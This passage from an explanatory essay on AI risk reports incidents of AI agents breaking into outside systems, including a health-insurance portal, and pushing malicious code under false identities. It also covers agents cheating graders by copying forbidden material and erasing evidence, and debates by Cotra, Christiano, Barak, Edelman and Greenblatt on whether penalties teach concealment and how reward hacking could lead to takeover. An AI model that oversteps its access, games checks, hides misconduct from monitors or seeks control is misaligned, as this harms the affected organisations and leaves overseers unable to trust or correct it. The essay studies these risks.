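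The July repair also shows the difference between learning through notes and learning through training. It cleared the message board, but agents had created a new one by 8 July. OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the old board existed, and its later review found that training had sometimes reinforced unauthorised communication between agents. Deleting the messages could not remove any habit the model had learned this way. The new board doesn't prove that training was the cause, because capable agents stuck on the same tasks might have thought of a message board again without it.

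OpenAI now requires a monitor to read the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, it used lessons from this incident to improve the monitors, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

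The Medicare case took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages released by the government. By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after a review of past training and testing. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff at the responsible agency, Services Australia, first saw the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in.

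At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and notifies affected organisations before it fully understands an incident, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. OpenAI reported a later breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours.

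The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) responded fastest. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off some safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of those runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

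General security monitoring alerted AISI to unusual data leaving its systems up to three days after the unauthorised activity began. AISI then began introducing tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of agents and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. In its report, AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped an attempt from succeeding.

Some of AISI's later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. An attempt can therefore help the next one even if nobody updates the model in between.

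### What the incidents reveal about the odds

None of these cases gives the chance of detecting an attempt, because nobody can count the attempts that remain unnoticed. But they show that the attempts weren't independent. At AISI, one alert led investigators to all ten runs. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. That review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age reports that it covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, and that OpenAI has informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

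Past attempts can therefore remain detectable for months if the developer keeps good records and has the resources to search them. This matters for an AI that might misbehave secretly, because the developer could find its old attempts and remove them from later training. Removing them helps less if the model has already learned from them.

A large number of attempts doesn't guarantee that outsiders will notice, either. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, so few people were likely to be watching. If each post had instead carried an independent 5% risk of detection, the first few dozen would almost certainly have drawn attention. OpenAI acknowledged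 that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode.

### Does punishing misconduct teach honesty or caution?

When developers catch an AI misbehaving, they can lower the score of that attempt. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that this can teach a model to behave, but can also teach it to avoid getting caught.

Cotra imagines a company that trains a model on many kinds of work, using human feedback and other measures of performance. The model becomes good at planning and learns how its training works. Its evaluators sometimes make mistakes, so deceiving them occasionally earns a higher score than being honest. Training then favours a model that does whatever scores best over one that is always honest. Cotra calls doing whatever scores best "playing the training game".

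Suppose the company catches the model in serious misconduct and penalises it heavily. Cotra expects this to greatly reduce the misconduct that the company can detect. But the model could learn from the penalty either never to misbehave or to misbehave only when nobody would find out in time to punish it.

An example shows why training might teach the second lesson rather than the first. Misconduct earns an extra point if nobody notices and loses 10 points if somebody does. Half of the opportunities for misconduct have a 40% chance of detection, and the other half have a 2% chance.

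| Behaviour | Average extra score per opportunity |
| --- | --- |
| Always misbehaves | −1.31 |
| Never misbehaves | 0 |
| Misbehaves only at the 2% risk | +0.39 |

The penalty makes constant misconduct a bad strategy, but selective misconduct still scores better than honesty. Raising the penalty to 50 points would make misconduct score worse than honesty in the low-risk cases too, though no penalty deters misconduct that has no chance of detection. The larger penalty would also make false alarms more harmful. If the monitor wrongly flagged an honest model in 1% of its tasks, the model would lose half a point per task on average and might learn to avoid difficult work altogether.

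Cotra worries most about an AI that could seize control before anyone could respond. The developer could not penalise that act afterwards, so penalties for smaller offences might merely teach the AI to wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra's conclusion depends on the strong assumptions that the company keeps building more powerful models without pausing, that its training method makes them extremely capable, and that it takes only basic precautions. She considers her exact scenario very unlikely, but thinks a more realistic version would lead to similar conclusions if these assumptions held. Her argument therefore doesn't imply that penalties always fail.

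Critics have replied that models may learn simple rules such as "don't harm people" early, before they can reason about how their training works. Obeying such rules almost always scores well, so later training would put little pressure on models to replace them with calculations about detection. On this view, penalising one kind of misconduct might strengthen a general habit of avoiding harm. Cotra answers that honesty can at best score as well as calculating whether dishonesty will be detected, and only if the model never sees a chance to gain from dishonesty in training. Removing every such chance would require unusually clever methods or extraordinary caution.

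Another objection is that a model can earn rewards without having reward as its goal. Training reinforces the actions a model tried, and those actions might come from many motives. Cotra's argument still partly holds, because a model with some other long-term goal could also behave well until misconduct would serve that goal. But the argument requires either that training rewards some unnoticed dishonesty or that the model works out on its own the advantage of waiting.

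OpenAI's 2026 report gives evidence that training sometimes rewards unnoticed misconduct. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward, so training reinforced the cheating. In a later review, OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

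The review also found that models sometimes tried to fool the automatic grader by erasing or altering evidence of how they had obtained an answer. This resembles the behaviour Cotra predicted. But OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately read. The models also described their intentions openly in their written reasoning, which a patient, secretive planner would presumably avoid.

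These observations don't establish that penalties taught the models to hide. OpenAI reviewed past training runs. A direct test would train similar models with and without penalties for caught misconduct, then compare how they behave when they expect not to be caught. OpenAI reports that it has patched the vast majority of the cheating methods it has observed, and that newer ones are more complex. This could be because more capable models can find more complicated shortcuts. Training could also have selected for complex methods because the simple ones no longer work.

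Besides penalising the misconduct they catch, developers can repair the weakness, remove the affected attempts from training and reward the model for choosing a better option. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the example above, an extra point for stopping would make honesty score better than misconduct even at a 2% risk of detection. The model could learn to stop too often, as Cursor's agent learned to ask too many questions, so developers would also have to check that it still attempts tasks it can complete.

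Developers can also keep some of their monitoring separate from training. If they penalise a model whenever its written reasoning reveals bad intentions, it could learn to write reasoning that looks more innocent. A monitor that alerts people without affecting the model's score is less likely to cause this. But if people respond to an alert by changing the model, they need a way to tell whether they have removed the misconduct or only the sign that revealed it.

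## Whether a catastrophe would require skills that only the world can grade

Penalties and monitors matter most if an AI could win a conflict with the people overseeing it. Winning might take political and strategic skills that no checker can score. The argument that real-world results can be used to check AI's work has as its fourth premise that AI will acquire these skills or won't need them. Barak and Edelman argued against this premise in detail in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022).

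### Two claims about long-term strategy

Computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect AI to overtake people at software, hacking and parts of science. In these fields, people can judge a finished piece of work without waiting for its real-world results. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, but nobody can assess a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

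They accept for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI that plans years ahead, but it would have to compete with people who use AI for everything except the final decisions. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They argue that AI could take control of the world only if the all-AI firm had a decisive advantage.

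They doubt that it would have one for two separate reasons. They expect AI to struggle to learn long-term strategy, and they think strategy would bring little advantage even to an AI that had learned it.

They argue mathematically that long attempts rarely produce a useful score to learn from when every step might lead to a dead end, because the chance of avoiding them all shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The chess program AlphaZero could also return to any position and try another move, which a company can't do.

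This describes training on a single final result. It applies less well when the agent gets feedback along the way. For example, because tests guide them as they work, agents now finish programming projects that would take a person months.

If the claim about advantage is right, better training wouldn't remove the obstacle, because the world itself is unpredictable. Complex weather models beat simple methods over a few days, but their lead shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are unpredictable in a similar way, so beyond some point a brilliant strategist would do no better than someone following sensible rules of thumb.

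They cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests as evidence. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. If fast reasoning were the key to leadership, they say, chief executives should come from the top 0.1%.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied in the comments that these scores show almost nothing, because chief executives also need experience and other abilities, and companies don't always pick the best candidate. A simple model supports him. Suppose the job requires 16 unrelated traits in equal measure, and boards hire the best person in 1,000 on the total. The people hired would average only about 0.84 standard deviations above the mean on each trait, even though every trait helps. Edelman agreed that this might be the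 weakest point in the essay.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with weather. Wealth and technology accumulate, so a small advantage can grow. A company that expands by 15% a year will be 2.4 times as large after 20 years as an equal-sized rival that expands by 10%, and its managers don't have to predict what year 20 will look like. Barak replied that simple strategies capture most of what is predictable in the long run, and that the rest is noise.

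He may be right about elaborate plans with many branching moves. But a company can also grow faster by making better short-term decisions, and he and Edelman expect AI to excel at those. They answer that the human-led firm would also have AI for those decisions. This assumes that the firm's AI engineers and advisers do what the firm wants.

### How short-term work could produce long-term goals

In his main reply, Christiano disputed that assumption. He thought AI could end up with long-term goals even if nobody wanted it to make long-term plans. He agreed that AI would probably be strongest at short, well-defined tasks, and that keeping it to such tasks could postpone the danger.

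Suppose a company scores a programming AI on how well its code runs in the first hour after release. Some attempts score well because the AI hid errors or altered the logs. The company discovers this weeks later and penalises those attempts. Ajeya Cotra argues that penalties like these may teach an AI either honesty or better concealment. Christiano adds that an AI that learns to hide evidence will have a reason to control what people find out long after its one-hour task ends. He guessed there was a 40% chance of a significant problem like this with the methods of the time.

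He also saw a 25% chance of serious trouble from a more speculative process. An AI that happened to acquire a long-term goal during training might earn high scores just to keep training from changing that goal.

Edelman answered that such deception would have to arise extremely consistently to defeat their argument, since otherwise people could use the AIs that weren't deceptive. Christiano agreed that inconsistent deception would be much less dangerous, but doubted that people could always tell which AIs to trust.

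Barak expected companies to divide the work among several AIs. One would propose a feature, another would write it and a third would look for faults. Each would have to show progress on a measure that people understand, such as how fast a page loads. Christiano compared the people in charge to managers who know nothing about software and have to settle disputes between senior engineers who care only about looking good that day. He was fairly optimistic that such a system could keep working beyond human ability, but thought nobody knew how far.

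The danger Christiano describes comes from AIs that are better than people at short-term work and don't share their users' aims. It doesn't require AIs to plan better than people, so Barak and Edelman could be right about both of their claims and still be wrong about the risk.

### Are hacking and research enough?

Three routes could lead to catastrophically dangerous AI despite the lack of a checker for strategy:

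- Checkable skills such as hacking, AI research and engineering could be powerful enough without unusual strategic skill.
- Strategic skill could transfer from training on checkable tasks.
- AI could learn strategy from the real-world results of its work.

Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, defended versions of all three in a 2026 debate with Dwarkesh Patel, published on the Dwarkesh Podcast as *Ryan Greenblatt*.

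He thinks AI could transform the world through research alone, even if it were mediocre at politics. It would need to be very good at designing chips, robots and factories, and at improving AI itself. Patel compared this to someone arriving in the 18th century with steamships, telegraphs and machine guns, who wouldn't need to be good at persuading parliament.

This route requires AI research to be checkable enough for AI to take it over, and the resulting technology to give AI or its users decisive power. The best evidence on the first condition is how well AI already does at software. Developers can also create small research tasks with clear scores, such as training a model to a given accuracy as quickly as possible. Greenblatt says current AIs can match mediocre human researchers in machine learning, but adds that such researchers aren't very useful. He expects AI to do all of this research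 by around 2030 or 2031, and then to make about four or five years' worth of progress in one year.

That speed is a guess based on other guesses. Greenblatt estimates that a developer could now train a model somewhat better than GPT-4 with the computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The whole industry has improved more than that since 2020 because it also used far more computing power. He therefore thinks that matching five years of overall progress without more computing power would take about eight years' worth of improvements in methods.

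Even AI research has parts that are hard to check. Greenblatt considers decisions about very large experiments the hardest, because a company gets only a few tries. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly disappointed its developers, and Patel says such failures are rumoured to come from subtle bugs. Developers can practise more on smaller models, but the lessons may not hold for larger ones. Chip factories and robots also need slow physical tests, so progress there could be much slower than in software.

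Another weakness of the comparison with the 18th century is that only the visitor has the new weapons. Barak and Edelman point out that people will have powerful AI too, and could use it to make computers much harder to break into. Christiano agreed that defenders might eventually win in computer security, even against more capable attackers, but he expected other vulnerabilities to be harder to fix. He also worried that the AIs used to defend people might join the attackers.

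A person can also supply the strategy. A government or criminal group that already knows what it wants could use an AI that is good only at hacking or weapons research. Barak and Edelman consider this a serious risk but leave it out of their argument, which is only about AI taking control. The broader claim that AI can't be catastrophically dangerous without progress on uncheckable tasks has to account for such misuse, which is possible even if strategy is hard for AI to learn.

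### Does strategic skill transfer?

An AI wouldn't need to know in advance how to run a chip factory or negotiate a treaty if it could learn quickly on the job. Greenblatt suggests training AI in a huge number of artificial environments where it has limited resources, must work out an unfamiliar situation and faces consequences for its mistakes. He thinks the habit of learning quickly would then carry over to real jobs. A similar possibility is a problem for Tom Reed's argument, namely that an AI could learn a business from a handful of experiences, as people do.

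In his best example, Greenblatt estimates that recent Anthropic models can understand a large program in under an hour about as well as a person who has spent a few weeks on it. Early 2025 models matched a person who had spent about a day, and neither generation matches someone with two years' experience of the program. He also says it is difficult to name a hard-to-check task at which models haven't improved a great deal since GPT-4. These are one researcher's impressions of general improvement, and they don't show how much of it came from training on checkable tasks.

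Patel doubted that this would be enough. He said that very clever people are often ineffective in fields they don't know, and that a brilliant new graduate asked to negotiate with Iran wouldn't know where to start. Greenblatt replied that a good generalist with time to practise and consult people would do fairly well, because most fields are shallow.

They also disagreed about what AI companies' spending shows. Patel cited a report that Google was paying nearly $2 billion for Mechanize, the company whose hand-built environments Reed uses as evidence of weak transfer. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel compared data to oil, which is about 1.5% of the economy, although the economy would stop without it. Neither spending figure settles the disagreement, because a small budget can pay for something essential, and a company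 might pay $2 billion for faster progress even if skills transfer well.

Patel's harder objection was that a developer might not be able to tell whether strategic skill had transferred. OpenAI didn't find out that GPT-4.5 was disappointing until it had trained and tried the model, and no quick test can reproduce a trade negotiation or a year of running a company. Greenblatt would watch how an AI handles unfamiliar real-world tasks over a few days and infer how it would handle longer ones.

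This assumes that success over days predicts success over months. In the simulated produce business, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly matched a simple buying rule in normal quarters but did far worse when missed deliveries could make it lose customers weeks later.

### A test with persuasion

Researchers can count the results of persuasion, even though it seems to be a matter of judgement. Barak and Edelman doubted that greater intelligence would help AI much with manipulating people, and compared the problem to talking a dog out of a bone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

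In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a written conversation with a person or an AI that tried to increase their support. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. A comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked and could check what the AI would have said at any point.

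| Human persuaders | Number | Gain in support, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had started out opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Coaching led the debaters to use more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

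Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points worse to 1.6 points better.

This result partly supports Barak and Edelman. The AI seems to have won mainly by supplying more information, which suggests it didn't find arguments beyond human understanding. But real campaigns have no reason to impose that speed limit.

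The experiment also provides some evidence of transfer. The persuaders were general models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. At human speed, they matched some of the world's best debaters. But companies don't publish all their training methods, and training on users' approval may already teach something close to persuasion.

In *This House Debates AI*, an older model, Llama 3.1, had done less well by a different measure, winning 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Outside raters chose the winners, so the test didn't measure whether anyone in the debates changed their mind.

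Persuasion would be fairly easy to train on real results because a company learns within minutes whether a person's opinion has changed or they have donated. The first experiment measured differences to within about 1.5 points, using roughly 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders. A company with millions of users could compare many approaches in a day, although it would need their consent or would have to infer their opinions from their behavior.

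The last experiment measured real donations to the charity Save the Children. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising company. Measuring donations answers the objection that people may say they have changed their minds without acting on it. But a donation is a small decision that one person can make alone, and no opponent was trying to talk the donor out of it.

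Political power depends on much more than persuading people in conversation. A politician has to get people's attention, hold together allies with conflicting interests, and make threats and promises that others believe. A legislator may be convinced by an argument and still vote with her party. The study's participants had already agreed to a conversation. Suppose a campaign could get only 2% of its opponents to agree to one. The AI's average lead over human persuaders among opponents was 16.5 percentage points, so using AI would win over an extra 0.33% of all opponents, or about one in 300. That might decide a close election, but the other side could use AI too.

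### From real-world results to a takeover

To learn strategy from real results, AI would need many completed attempts at strategic work and a training method that could link the results to particular decisions. The best evidence that training works outside artificial tests comes from results that arrive quickly, such as the user reactions Cursor trains on. Greenblatt expects companies to extend this training on real results. If an AI did a task badly at work, its developer could build a training environment around that task. If an AI proposed a research method that worked well, the developer could reward the decisions that led to it.

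Nobody has shown that training AI on real-world results works for strategy over months or years. Even with a simulator that removed the wait for outcomes, training on a produce wholesaler's results didn't clearly raise its profit. If Barak and Edelman are right about chaos, training on more results may also help little.

Greenblatt's argument about takeover is compatible with slow progress on strategy. In the Dwarkesh Podcast debate, he described how it could start with reward hacking:

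1. Training rewards some cheating that nobody notices, and models develop a general desire for high scores.
2. Companies discover some of the cheating later and penalise it, which teaches some models to conceal it for longer.
3. AIs take over most research and other work, including the monitoring of other AIs. People no longer understand the work well enough to judge whether a warning is true.
4. For some AIs, taking control becomes a more reliable way to get a high score than doing the task. Many others join in, or one group secretly trains its own aims into the next model.

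By step 4, people have already given AI the factories, computers and authority that it would otherwise have to win by political skill. Christiano made a similar point in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk. He said that if people delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they eventually couldn't undo it, because the AIs could stop them.

Patel accepted that reward hacking could become very destructive. He had once thought training reinforced only the particular tricks a model had tried. He changed his mind after an AI in the UK AI Security Institute's tests used a false identity to push malicious code, a trick he doubted it had practised in training. Outsiders can't check whether it had, because they don't know everything the training contained.

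He still found the final step unconvincing. An AI pursuing a high score could break into the developer's computers, change the score and stop there. A dishonest AI executive might inflate a quarter's profits and bankrupt the company six months later, which would be terrible but would leave people in control. He also saw no reason for billions of AIs from competing companies to join one conspiracy.

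Greenblatt replied that developers would protect the scores after a few such break-ins, which might favour AIs that wait for a better opportunity. AIs from one developer also tend to share traits. He said Google had found that its models were prone to despair, apparently because of training data from earlier models, and that the trait persisted after staff removed every visibly gloomy example. Models that share memory could also influence one another directly. AIs could therefore acquire the same flaw, but they would need much more than that to coordinate a takeover.

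Patel expected smaller disasters to alarm people into acting before a catastrophe. Greenblatt thought they might, but he also thought competition between companies, or between the United States and China, could lead people to settle for fixes that only hid the problem. He put the chance of some kind of AI takeover by 2040, including scenarios he hadn't described, at about 35% to 40%. He said the arguments are complicated and he may have got many of them wrong. Patel ended the debate more worried about reward hacking but still not persuaded that a takeover was very likely.

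### When measurable results cause the harm

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a slower catastrophe that doesn't need a conspiracy. If he wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice, he can try different messages and count which ones work. He can't use the same trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. AI will make people much better at reaching goals they can measure, and Christiano fears it will do less for the goals they can't.

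His other examples include policing. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them. An AI that runs the police makes reporting so tedious that only 40% of victims do it. Even if the true number of burglaries rises to 1,100, recorded burglaries fall from 600 to 440, so the AI's score improves by 27% although the town has become less safe.

At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures, as Cursor did when it corrected its rewards. Christiano expects this to become harder as AI makes the world more complicated, until people need AI to choose the measures too. Companies would then make ever higher profits by manipulating customers and regulators, and governments would pass laws that only seemed to help. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

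The essay also describes a sudden version, in which some AIs seek influence for its own sake and behave well until a crisis makes it impossible for people to recover control. This is close to Greenblatt's scenario. The slow version more directly challenges the claim that AI will be safe as long as it stays weak at uncheckable tasks. If Christiano is right, it is dangerous for an AI to be excellent at improving metrics while being poor at judging what people want.

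*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the slow version of the catastrophe is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim a decisive objection. The original essay's weak point is its prediction that people will lose the ability to correct bad measures. Companies already pursue profit at other people's expense, and courts, journalists and competitors restrain them to some extent. AI could help those groups too, for example by interviewing burglary victims who never went to the police.

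Barak takes nearly the opposite view of measurement. He thinks simple measures will help keep people in control, because an AI that has to show faster page loads can't just ask people to trust a plan they don't understand. This works well when the measure covers most of what people want, but loading speed doesn't show whether a page misleads its readers.

In the discussion of Barak and Edelman's essay, one commenter compared the danger to climate change, which governments and large companies have been slow to address despite decades of evidence. Edelman replied that climate change is hard to address because nearly all the harm falls on people other than the polluters. He thought a company using a dishonest AI would itself face serious risks, as it would from shoddy accounting, and so would have an incentive to fix the problem. But he was unsure, and agreed that the argument for worry would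 be convincing if nearly all the harm fell on others.

The answer probably depends on the case. A company whose AI falsifies the accounts may go bankrupt, but if a campaign's AI wins an election by misleading voters, most of the harm falls on the voters.
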